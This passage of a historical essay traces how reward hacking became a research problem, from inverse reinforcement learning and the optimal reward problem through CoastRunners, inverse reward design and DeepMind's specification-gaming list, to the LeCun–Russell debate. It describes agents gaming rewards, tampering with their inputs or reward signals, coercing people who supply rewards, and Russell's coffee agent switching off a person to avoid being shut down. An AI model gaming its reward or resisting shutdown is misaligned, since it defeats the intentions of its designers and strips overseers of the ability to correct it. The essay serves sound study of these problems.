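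But the theorem protects only against loopholes that the bonus introduces. It preserves whatever policy is best under the ordinary reward, even if that reward is flawed. If a designer adds a potential-based bonus to the reward of the robot that tips out its own bin, tipping out the bin remains the best policy.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

If people are bad at writing rewards, a designer might get the reward from somewhere else. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to find the reward that would explain observed behaviour. According to an introduction on LessWrong, Russell was partly interested in people and animals, whose rewards nobody can observe directly. He was also interested in apprenticeship, since a machine can learn a task more easily if it knows what an expert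 is trying to achieve.

Abbeel and Ng's example is driving on a highway. A good driver keeps a safe distance and a reasonable speed, stays away from the curb and pedestrians, and avoids changing lanes too often. To write the reward, a designer has to put a number on each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write a reward for driving well. They point out that people teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating, not by giving them a reward function.

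A machine that copies a demonstrator's actions on a highway will face different traffic every time. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that even small changes in an environment are likely to change the best policy, while the reward can stay the same. Ng and Russell call the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a sentence quoted by The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Abbeel and Ng say that all of reinforcement learning rests on this presupposition, and that it makes learning the reward a natural approach. This is the most direct evidence that the thinking behind the designer's-error view also started research. These researchers took the reward to define the task, saw that people could not write it down, and concluded that someone should find a better way to obtain it.

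Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of known *features*, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The expert's average return is then the same weighted sum of the *feature expectations*, which are the average discounted totals of each feature over the expert's driving. If the learner's feature expectations match the expert's, its average return does too, whatever the weights are.

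Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights. It repeats these two steps until no choice of weights gives the expert more than a tiny advantage. Some mixture of the policies then performs almost as well as the expert, and they proved an upper limit on how many rounds this takes. The final weights may differ from the expert's real ones.

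Somebody still has to choose the features. If driving on the shoulder isn't one of them, a car could match the expert on every listed feature and still drive on the shoulder. The guarantee weakens gradually in such cases, and the possible loss depends on how much the unlisted features contribute to the true reward. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a designer could inspect the policies and choose an acceptable one, which would prevent this behavior if the designer noticed it.

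Recovering the true reward is much harder than matching the expert, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of 0 for everything makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with anything an expert does. The theorem about bonuses also shows that adding any potential-based bonus to the true reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so an observer who sees only optimal behaviour can't distinguish the true reward from infinitely many others.

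The ambiguity from potential-based bonuses is harmless, because such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in other environments too. Other ambiguities matter a great deal. For example, someone watching a good player in the CoinRun training levels can't tell whether the player wants the coin or the end of the level.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls this problem "degeneracy" and suggests, as a rule of thumb, choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives most clearly. That excludes a reward that is always 0, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that more varied evidence can help, as moving the coin around during training does. If an agent acts with a certain amount of randomness, demonstrations under two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments,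 determine its reward up to a constant.

Inverse reinforcement learning was a serious response to the difficulty of writing rewards, but it was not mainly motivated by exploits. Abbeel and Ng were concerned that adjusting rewards by hand was laborious, which they thought kept people from using reinforcement learning more widely.

### Giving the agent a different goal

Both approaches assume that the agent should pursue what the designer wants. In 2009 and 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and their collaborators questioned this assumption. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) ask whether an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's and note that this question "is seldom asked". They separate the agent's reward from the designer's. The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward for the agent that best serves the designer.

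One of their experiments takes place on a grid of nine squares, divided into three dead-end corridors. A simulated bird looks for a worm, which is always at the end of one of the corridors. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can sense where it is and whether it is hungry, but it can't see the worm until it reaches the worm's square, and it has no memory of where it has looked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

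The obvious reward is 1 for each worm. Sorg and colleagues compared it with a reward that adds a bonus for variety, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same observed situation. An action repeated immediately earns a bonus of 0, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9. They searched for the best weights for worms and variety, then ran each agent for 200,000 steps in 200 trials.

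| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for worms | 0.086 |
| Acting at random | 60 |
| Rewarded for worms and variety | 745 |
| Able to keep track of where the worm might be | 1,153 |

The bird with the designer's own reward ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. It had probably found a worm in one place and kept going back there. It treated actions it had never tried as having no effect, so it did not look elsewhere. The bonus for variety made the bird leave places it had just visited, which partly made up for its lack of memory. The best reward the researchers found gave variety a weight of 0.989 and eating worms only 0.147. The agent served the designer's goal well because it mostly pursued something the designer did not care about.

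The benefit depends on the agent's limitations. In a related experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and it sometimes needed to look eight steps ahead to find a way to the food. Birds that planned between one and seven steps ahead generally ate more with a specially designed reward. Birds that planned eight or more steps ahead did as well with the designer's own reward as with any other. Birds that did not plan at all gained nothing, because they acted at random whatever the reward.

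The best reward may even reverse the designer's preferences. In another of Sorg's simulations, the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04, and an agent has to carry a worm across the grid to catch a fish. It needs about 12,000 steps to learn this. An agent with between 12,000 and 25,000 steps in total can learn to fish but has too little time left to benefit. The best reward then favors worms and penalizes fish, so that the agent doesn't waste time on fishing. Fishing becomes worthwhile at 26,000 steps if the agent has the best reward for its total number of steps, compared with 40,000 if its reward preserves the designer's ranking.

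These results make it harder to say when a reward is mistaken. The designer wants fish, yet a reward that makes fish unpleasant produces a better result than one that states the designer's goal exactly. A designer who discovered such a reward might well call it a bug. The theorem about potential-based bonuses doesn't help here, because these bonuses preserve the policy that is best for an agent with unlimited time, and this agent will never reach that policy. Sorg shows that for some limited agents the best reward is not potential-based.

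Separating the two rewards also made exploits measurable, although the researchers didn't describe it that way. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an animal that gains fitness only by eating but can't eat while thirsty, so water is useful only as a means to food. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps and recorded the fitness each produced. Every function that beat the best one rewarding only eating also penalized thirst, and the best of them lowered a hungry animal's reward by 0.04 when it was also thirsty. Other functions rewarded not being thirsty so highly that the animals drank instead of eating.

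Singh and colleagues got a similar result the next year with 54,000 reward functions and an animal that has to open boxes to find food. The best reward functions gave the animal some reward for opening boxes. Under others, it kept both boxes open more often than under the best one but didn't take the time to eat. In both experiments, the animal earned high reward by pursuing a means at the expense of the end. The researchers knew how much reward each activity brought and how much fitness resulted, which is the information needed to detect an exploit. But they were looking for the best reward functions, and mentioned the bad ones mainly to show that the balance was delicate.

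This work grew into a small research programme. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced the exhaustive search with an algorithm that improves the agent's reward while the agent is running. The algorithm still uses the designer's reward to measure whether a change is an improvement. If the designer's reward omits a penalty for driving on the shoulder of the road, the algorithm will find a reward that is very effective at getting the agent to its destination, but the agent may drive on the shoulder to get there.

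### Agents that tamper with their inputs

Two papers from a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (machines with abilities as broad as a person's) came closer to treating exploits as a general problem. Both consider an agent that changes the signal it receives instead of the part of the world the signal is supposed to measure.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagine a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They consider what four kinds of idealized agent would do with the box. An agent that maximizes reward would use it to show itself the highest possible reward. An agent that pursues a goal would use it to make the goal appear reached. An agent that tries to predict its observations would feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment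 would leave the box alone, because made-up observations would teach it nothing about that environment.

Ring and Orseau also consider what happens if the environment can alter the agent's program. A reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box can then get maximum reward as long as its program stays intact. They conclude that, in reasonable circumstances, it would behave just like an agent whose only task is to survive. What the designer meant the reward to encourage would no longer affect its behavior.

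Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value*, argues that an agent built to maximize reward has reward as its goal, and a sufficiently capable one will work against its designers whenever that brings more. Designers can try to arrange the environment so that only useful work earns reward, but the agent then has an incentive to undo the arrangement. Dewey's alternative is an agent that is uncertain about its objective and treats what it observes as evidence about it. Roughly, it chooses the action with the highest value of

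Σ (probability that an objective is the right one) × (how well the action serves that objective)

where the sum is over all the objectives it considers possible. Suppose the can-collecting robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its designer wants a tidy floor and a 30% chance that the designer wants as many cans as possible to go into the bin. Tipping out the bin and refilling it scores 0 for the tidy floor and 5 for the cans, while honest collection scores 4 and 2. Tipping is then worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and honest collection 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4, so the robot does the honest work.

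Someone still has to specify what counts as evidence about the objective, and a mistake there could be as damaging as a mistake in the reward. An agent that can influence the evidence might also make an easy objective look like the right one. But Dewey moved part of the problem from the reward to the design of the agent, which the designer's-error view had tended not to examine.

A defender of that view can correctly say that these designers broke Sutton and Barto's rule that the agent must not be able to set its own reward. Lenat applied the same rule when he put part of Eurisko's code out of the program's reach. Ring, Orseau and Dewey doubt that anyone could enforce it against a very capable agent that acts in the real world. In 2011 they had no such agent to test, and their papers consist of arguments about idealized agents, some with unlimited computing power. The arguments establish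 what such an agent would have reason to do, but not whether the learning programs of the time would ever learn to do it.

### Name, cases, benchmark and theory

A research problem usually has a name, a collection of known cases, a benchmark to measure progress and some theory. By 2015, exploits had a partial theory but little of the rest.

Some particular kinds of exploit had names. Ng and colleagues refer to well-known "bugs" in reward shaping. People who discussed advanced AI used "wireheading", a term borrowed from experiments in which animals stimulate their own brains, for agents that tamper with their reward. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a goal in a way that defeats the intentions of those who set it. But reinforcement learning researchers had no general term that covered the circling bicycle, the heuristic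 in Eurisko and the paused game of Tetris, which made it difficult even to search for earlier cases.

Nobody had published a substantial collection of cases. Ng, Harada and Russell discussed the bicycle and the soccer agent together, and these two examples were enough to motivate a theorem but not to show how common such behaviour was or what made it likely.

There was no widely used benchmark for exploits either, and ordinary benchmarks were unlikely to reveal them. Sorg notes that researchers usually train and evaluate an agent with the same reward function. An agent that exploits a loophole then gets an excellent evaluation. Detecting the exploit requires a second score that measures what the designer wanted and is not used in training. Singh and colleagues used both kinds of score to compare thousands of rewards in 2009, so the method was available. But no one held a faulty reward fixed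 and tested whether more capable agents exploited it more.

The theory was better developed but covered only parts of the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell explained the exploits that come from badly designed bonuses, and assumed that the underlying reward was right. Ring, Orseau and Dewey explained why an agent might tamper with its inputs. Neither theory covers a car that drives on the shoulder because the designer left something out of the reward. That exploit involves no bonus and no tampering, and omissions like it were probably the most common case.

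### Did the view cause the gap?

Under the designer's-error view, every exploit had a satisfying explanation and an obvious remedy. Researchers may naturally have stopped asking questions once they had both, which would fit the habit of adjusting the reward and moving on. But none of the researchers discussed here cited the designer's fault as a reason not to study exploits, so the evidence that the view caused the neglect is circumstantial, and other explanations fit the same facts.

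Weak agents are one such explanation. An exploit requires an agent capable enough to find the loophole, and for much of this period the main difficulty was getting agents to learn anything at all, as with the bird that ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. Even the research on rewards was largely about learning speed. Ng, Harada and Russell presented potential-based bonuses as a way to reduce learning time as well as to avoid bugs, and Laud and DeJong (2003) continued the theory of shaping in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*.

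The stakes were also low. A simulated bicycle that rides in circles harms no one, and its designers can usually correct the reward in less time than it takes to write a paper about the error. Murphy lost about six weekends to a faulty objective, which was annoying but gave little reason to start a research field.

When Dewey and the team of Ring and Orseau wrote their papers in 2011, they had no better evidence of exploits than anyone else, but they imagined very capable agents that could do great harm. They concluded that reward-seeking agents pose a general problem. This suggests that expectations about ability and stakes mattered more than views about who was to blame. The evidence is weak, because people who worry about powerful machines are more likely to write such papers.

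Researchers in evolutionary computation did not rely on the reward hypothesis, yet they too left their cases mostly uncollected until 2020, despite Sims's early warning. The reward hypothesis can't explain that delay. But these researchers had a similar habit of blaming the fitness function or the simulator, so the view that loopholes are the designer's error may still have contributed to it.

Training and evaluating an agent with the same reward probably held research back more than blaming the reward function did. Niekum describes the usual approach in reinforcement learning as assuming "a given reward function that is part of the problem". Singh, Lewis and Barto consider this a strength but also a weakness, because it postpones questions about what makes a good reward. If the given reward is the only measure of success, an exploit does not count as a failure, so nobody is to blame for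 it. Someone who calls the exploit the designer's error has at least noticed that the designer wanted something else.

People who noticed the difference produced inverse reinforcement learning, the optimal reward problem and the theorem about bonuses. The designer's-error view encouraged this work but also limited it, because it led researchers to look for a better reward rather than study how agents behave when the reward is still wrong. Studying that behavior became pressing only when agents were good enough at finding loopholes that designers met them regularly. Weak agents and low stakes therefore seem to explain most of the delay, with the designer's-error view as a contributing cause.

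## What changed when reward hacking was named a research problem?

In 2016, researchers began to treat loopholes in rewards as a general problem with common causes. Within four years, the problem had a name, a set of test environments and a public list of about 60 cases. Some researchers also held the agent partly responsible, expecting it to allow for mistakes in its reward. But many still traced exploits to badly specified tasks, and disagreed mainly about how hard it is to specify a task well.

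### Six sources of reward hacking

The name "reward hacking" came into common use through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper describes five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine learning systems. One is reward hacking, in which the objective has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might shut its eyes. Another is negative side effects, in which the objective ignores something that matters, as when a robot knocks over a vase because it is in the way.

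Amodei and colleagues considered the view that bad objectives only show the incompetence of individual designers and are not a topic for machine learning research. They replied that exploits had appeared in so many different areas that the problem probably had general causes, and they listed six.

*Goodhart's law* is the easiest of these to blame on the designer. It holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a cleaning robot that normally uses bleach in proportion to how much it cleans. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, it pours bleach down the drain. *Feedback loops* are a related mistake. If an algorithm shows popular advertisements in larger type, they attract more clicks and become more popular still, so a brief early lead can become permanent. A colleague might have questioned either measure beforehand,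 although bleach use did track cleaning until the robot began to maximize it.

*Complicated systems* have more loopholes for much the same reason that long programs have more bugs. An agent might find a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write into memory it should not touch, and use it to give itself an enormous reward. A programmer made that error, but nobody writes large programs without errors, and an agent with more strategies is more likely to find one it can use.

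*Abstract rewards* refer to concepts such as tidiness, which a neural network may have to learn from examples. Such a network can give extremely high scores to unusual inputs that no person would rate highly. No designer specified those scores, so the fault lies at least partly in the method used to learn the reward, not the method used to train the agent.

*Partially observed goals* are even harder to call the designer's mistake. The cleaning robot's goal is a clean office, but its camera shows only part of it, so the designer has to reward what the camera shows. Amodei and colleagues point out that some reward based on the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. The reward hypothesis implies that such a reward exists, but they add that it often depends on the past in complicated ways and is "prohibitively hard to use in practice".

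*Environmental embedding* means that something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward. An agent that can act widely enough in the world could tamper with it. Sutton and Barto's textbook rules this out by requiring that the agent be unable to set its own reward, but Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully meet this requirement, because some sequence of actions could always physically replace the reward. They worry most about cases where a person supplies the reward, since the agent then has an incentive to coerce that person. If every possible reward can be tampered with in some way, no one has made a mistake merely by choosing a reward that can be.

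"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests remedies that go beyond choosing a better reward. Of its ten suggestions, careful engineering and a cap on the maximum reward would have been familiar to any designer. Others change the agent or add a second system. For example, a designer could penalize an agent for planning to overwrite its reward function, because a later penalty is useless if the agent has already replaced it. The reward function could be an agent that searches for situations the first agent rates highly and people rate poorly. Or the designer could install "trip wires", which are loopholes left in deliberately so that the agent can be shut down if it uses one, although a very capable agent might recognize these and exploit something else.

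Amodei and colleagues called these ideas preliminary and acknowledged that developers of simple systems could often correct an exploit before it did much harm. They suggested that one reason for the earlier neglect was that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward dangerously. This supports the explanation that weak agents had delayed the research more than the habit of blaming designers had.

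### The boat that never finished the race

Six months later, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published the case that became the standard illustration, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The case involved CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

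The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It often caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average it scored 20% higher than human players, and its score was higher than anyone could achieve by completing the course normally.

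The title places the fault in the reward function, and "in the wild" suggests that the researchers came across this function, which is accurate because the score was part of the game. It was not obviously a bad score for human players, who already know that the point of a race is to win. Training an agent on the score caused the trouble, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that this decision was theirs: "We assumed the score the player earned would reflect the informal goal". The faulty reward therefore had two sets of designers, since OpenAI took a rule that suited the game makers' purpose and used it for a different one.

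Clark and Amodei are less one-sided than their title suggests. They open by saying that reinforcement learning *algorithms* can break in surprising ways, and they call for both better ways to specify goals and algorithms that do not try to subvert their environments. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, includes the case and lists "AI" as the main cause. Circling the lagoon can thus count as a fault in the reward, in the algorithm or in the AI as a whole, depending on who is describing it.

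OpenAI suggested three ways to reduce such problems besides designing rewards more carefully. The agent could imitate people playing the game, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate some of its attempts, and a very small number of ratings might have been enough to stop the circling. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward for this one. Clark and Amodei warned that this inference might be wrong. If driving off the road does little harm in most racing games, the agent may conclude that it also matters little in a game where the stakes are higher. All three methods use evidence about the intended objective from outside the written reward.

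### Treating the written reward as evidence

In Sutton and Barto's textbook, the reward defines the task. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should instead treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Singh, Lewis and their collaborators had asked which reward would best suit an agent of limited ability. *Inverse Reward Design* focuses on the designer's limitations, which give the agent reason to expect mistakes in the reward.

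Their example is an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so her reward favours short routes and penalizes grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into it. Alice tested her reward in an environment without lava, where a reward that penalizes lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it. A robot that takes this into account can infer that she might have meant either.

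To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward for a route is a weighted sum of its *features*, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Let w* be the weights that express what the designer really wants, w̃ the weights of the proxy reward she wrote, and M̃ the training environment. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that pursues w̃ in M̃. The probability that a designer with the true weights w* writes the proxy w̃ is then

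P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃)

The product w*ᵀφ̃ measures how good the robot's behaviour in training is by the designer's real standards. Under the formula, she is therefore more likely to write a proxy that produces better behaviour in training. β represents her skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best one.

Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that some set of weights w is what she really wants, given the proxy she wrote:

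P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot assigned to w before it saw the proxy. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy she might have written, which makes the probabilities of the proxies sum to 1.

In an invented example, Alice must choose between two proxies. On her training map, one sends the robot to the target over dirt, and the other sends it by an equally long route over four cells of grass. She chooses the dirt proxy. The robot starts out thinking that each cell of grass is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1 to her. If β is 1, a designer who dislikes grass chooses the dirt proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98, while one who likes grass chooses it with probability of about 0.02. The robot can therefore be about 98% sure that Alice dislikes grass. If β is 0.25, it can be only about 73% sure, because a less skilled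 designer is more likely to choose the wrong proxy.

The training map has no lava, so a designer who wants to avoid lava and one who doesn't mind it are equally likely to write this proxy, at any value of β. The proxy therefore doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava, even if it explicitly gives lava a weight of 0.

Uncertainty about the reward weights won't by itself keep the robot out of the lava. An agent that maximizes its expected reward behaves as if the average of the possible weights were certainly correct. Suppose the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. A short route takes five steps and crosses one cell of lava, while a route around it takes nine. The robot assigns equal probability to three possibilities: crossing lava adds 10, adds nothing or subtracts 10.

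| | Short route over lava | Long route around it |
|---|---|---|
| If lava is worth +10 | 25 | 11 |
| If lava is worth 0 | 15 | 11 |
| If lava is worth −10 | 5 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | 5 | 11 |

A robot that maximizes its average reward across the plausible weights crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample from those weights and have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which here is the long one.

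### The lava experiment

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The paper compared how often robots entered lava cells when they used inverse reward design and when they maximized the proxy reward literally.

In the simpler versions, the robot had an indicator for each kind of terrain. One version tested for side effects by using a proxy reward written for a map without lava. Another simulated reward hacking by giving the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that took the proxy reward literally could head for the lava, while the robot that used inverse reward design went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

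The harder versions had no indicator for lava. Each kind of terrain produced a different pattern of 50-dimensional readings, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. In one version, the researchers fitted the proxy directly to readings from the known terrain, using +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the other, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy then scored the labels.

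Inverse reward design reduced the number of runs that ended in lava, both in the simple versions and when the researchers fitted the proxy to the raw readings. All the methods did much worse with the classifier. It had no label for lava, so there was a fair chance it would mistake at least one lava cell for a target, which would then attract the robot.

The experiment shows that the idea can work in a small world, but no human designers took part. The model assumes that designers make independent, random errors, whereas real designers may share a systematic blind spot. The true reward also has to be roughly a weighted sum of the available features, or the robot will not consider it. A cautious robot also avoids everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would stay away from a giant pot of gold as well as from lava, and they expected that asking the designer questions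 would make better use of its uncertainty.

More importantly for exploits, the method also assumes that the proxy leads to fairly good behaviour in the training environment, so it protects only against loopholes that appear later. The CoastRunners lagoon was in the training game from the start. If the boat applied inverse reward design to that game, it would treat its own circling as evidence of what OpenAI wanted. A description of the kind of race OpenAI had imagined would help, but somebody would have to supply it.

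Inverse reward design still changes what people can reasonably expect of an agent. Alice's omission remains a cause of the accident, but if a robot can be built to recognize that she never considered lava, a robot that ignores this also has a design flaw.

### DeepMind's list and the division of credit

The field also gained a benchmark and a collection of cases. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) published a set of small environments for testing problems such as side effects and reward gaming. The agent is scored on both its reward and a performance function hidden from it, so an exploit shows up as high reward with poor performance.

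Three years later, a DeepMind team that included several of the same people published an essay to accompany a list of about 60 examples, collected from earlier lists and other researchers. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and was rewarded according to the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over instead.

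Krakovna and colleagues consider the flipped block a good sign for a researcher developing learning algorithms, because the agent found a new way to earn the reward, but a problem for someone who wants stacked blocks. They credit the algorithm with ingenuity and attribute such behaviour to misspecification of the task, "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", which puts the blame for the result on whoever specified the task. They say that with AlphaGo's Move 37, equal ingenuity produced a brilliant move because the task was specified correctly. They add that surprising solutions lie on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable, with no objective way to tell them apart.

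This is nearly the original form of the designer's-error view, four years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It is plausible for the Lego block, because the researchers could have written a better reward that also required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one.

It is less informative for other cases, because Krakovna and colleagues define "task specification" very broadly, to include the training environment, any extra rewards and even assumptions that never occurred to the designer. One simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They count this as misspecification because the designer had wrongly assumed that the simulated physics would not allow it. Another agent, trained on people's judgements of whether it had grasped an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera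 so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Here the error came from a person misjudging an image. If all of this belongs to the specification, almost nothing can count as a flaw in the algorithm.

Krakovna and colleagues seem to see the difficulty, since they ask whether people could design agents that correct false assumptions instead of exploiting them. If such agents are possible, an algorithm that exploits a false assumption lacks something that a better algorithm would have.

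Their other main point is that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit where a poorer one would produce something closer to the intended outcome. Designers therefore have to specify tasks more accurately as algorithms improve. The theorems in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* later showed how rarely a proxy is completely safe from such exploits.

They also describe CoastRunners differently from OpenAI. They treat the points for hitting targets as a badly designed shaping reward, meant to guide the boat towards finishing, while OpenAI describes the game's score as the entire reward. The difference affects the remedy. If the points were a bonus on top of a reward for finishing, designers could make them harmless by converting them into a potential-based bonus. If the points were the entire reward, the same correction would give every route the same return, and the boat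 would have no reason to finish or do anything else. Designers would first have to add a reward for finishing.

### What the standard textbook added

Changes to the field's standard textbook show how far opinion had moved by 2018. The tables of contents for the 1998 edition and for Sutton and Barto's 2014–2015 draft of the second edition list no section on designing rewards or on safety. In the published second edition, section 17.4 covers the design of reward signals, and section 17.6, the last in the book, discusses the dangers of artificial intelligence.

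In section 17.4, Sutton and Barto write that agents can discover unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward, and that some of these may be undesirable or even dangerous. They call this "a longstanding and critical challenge" for any method based on optimization. In their maze exercise, they presented an exploit as something for a student to diagnose and repair, but here they present it as a risk that comes with the method. They add that evolution took millions of years to produce the reward signals in human brains, so nobody should expect that designing a good one will always be easy.

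In Section 17.6, Sutton and Barto explain why even a careful designer may be surprised. A reward specifies a task indirectly, and the designer cannot know how closely the agent will fulfil their wishes until it has finished learning. Sutton and Barto say that probably everyone who has worked with reinforcement learning has seen a system find an unexpected way to get a lot of reward. Sometimes this solves the problem in a nice new way, and sometimes it violates "considerations that the system designer may never have thought about". They compare the problem to Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and causes a flood. They also quote Wiener, who repeated his earlier warning in 1964 with the story of a magic monkey's paw.

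The older view persists, though. Sutton and Barto warn of bad outcomes if people deploy reinforcement learning "carelessly", and say that careful reward design is essential for any agent that acts in the real world without human vetting or an easy way to interrupt it. They also list remedies from engineering, including constraints on what the system may do, policies that avoid risk and the use of several objectives at once, and they want researchers to adapt the methods that keep automatic controllers for aircraft and chemical plants stable. They expect the hazards will not be completely different from those engineers have managed before, but they call making such agents acceptably safe one of the most pressing areas for research.

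These additions may not be due to the work of 2016, even though the earlier draft lacked them. Section 17.6 refers to Goethe, to Wiener and to Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, all influences that were available before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared.

### Would only a foolish designer do it?

In 2019, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell publicly debated how foolish an objective must be to be dangerous. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019), then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so lacks the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. Russell, who had posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning and helped to develop inverse reward design, replied that an ordinary task is enough to produce dangerous behaviour.

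*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell imagines an agent whose only reward is for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the agent off, however small the chance, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. Russell says the agent will necessarily press the button, even without hatred, a desire for power or a built-in survival instinct.

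If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%, the expected return is 0.99 from ignoring the person and 1 from pressing the button. Russell calls this a simple mathematical observation, and he is right if pressing the button takes no extra step. If it takes one extra step and the discount factor is 0.9, the return from pressing falls to 0.9, so the agent fetches the coffee without pressing. But this does not make LeCun's argument right, because an agent that discounted future reward less, or was more likely to be switched off, would still press the button.

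LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. This answer is stronger than it may seem, because engineers normally test weaker versions before building a superhuman machine, see what goes wrong and add whatever was missing. In the coffee example, a penalty of 1 for pressing the button makes the agent leave it alone, and any competent designer who had heard Russell's argument would include such a penalty.

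Russell's side can reply that the penalty covers only the button. The agent could also lock the door, hide, or persuade the person to leave, and a designer would have to anticipate each of these. Competent people do miss such things. The researchers who trained the CoastRunners boat were experts on this problem, yet they missed an exploit in a simple game. LeCun could fairly answer that they noticed it at once and that it did no harm.

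LeCun and Russell both trace the danger to the objective, so their dispute is mainly about whether designers will see the first serious exploit in time to correct it. LeCun's confidence depends on timely correction, which fails in Russell's example because the agent switches off the person who could correct it. A later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* often agrees with Russell and with Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer in the debate, but finds that "confusion hangs thick in the air" on all sides.

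### Rewards that users correct

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint by David Silver and Richard Sutton, predicts that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. Many quantities in the world could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, heart rate and energy consumption. But Silver and Sutton concede that an agent that pursues only one such quantity does not seem steerable towards whatever people want. Their solution makes correction part of the design. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes this solution at length and then attacks it.

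Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. The network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who asks to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the network to "identify and correct any misalignment". The agent would thus learn from the measured quantities, while the choice of quantities would change to increase the user's satisfaction.

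This proposal is attractive because nobody has to foresee the exploit. If the agent finds a way to raise the step count without any exercise, the user will notice they are no fitter and say so, and the network will give less weight to steps. A modest amount of feedback could guide a lot of learning. The proposal also drops the weakest assumption of the designer's-error view, that somebody should have written the right reward at the start. Silver and Sutton present it as a sketch and say other approaches may work too.

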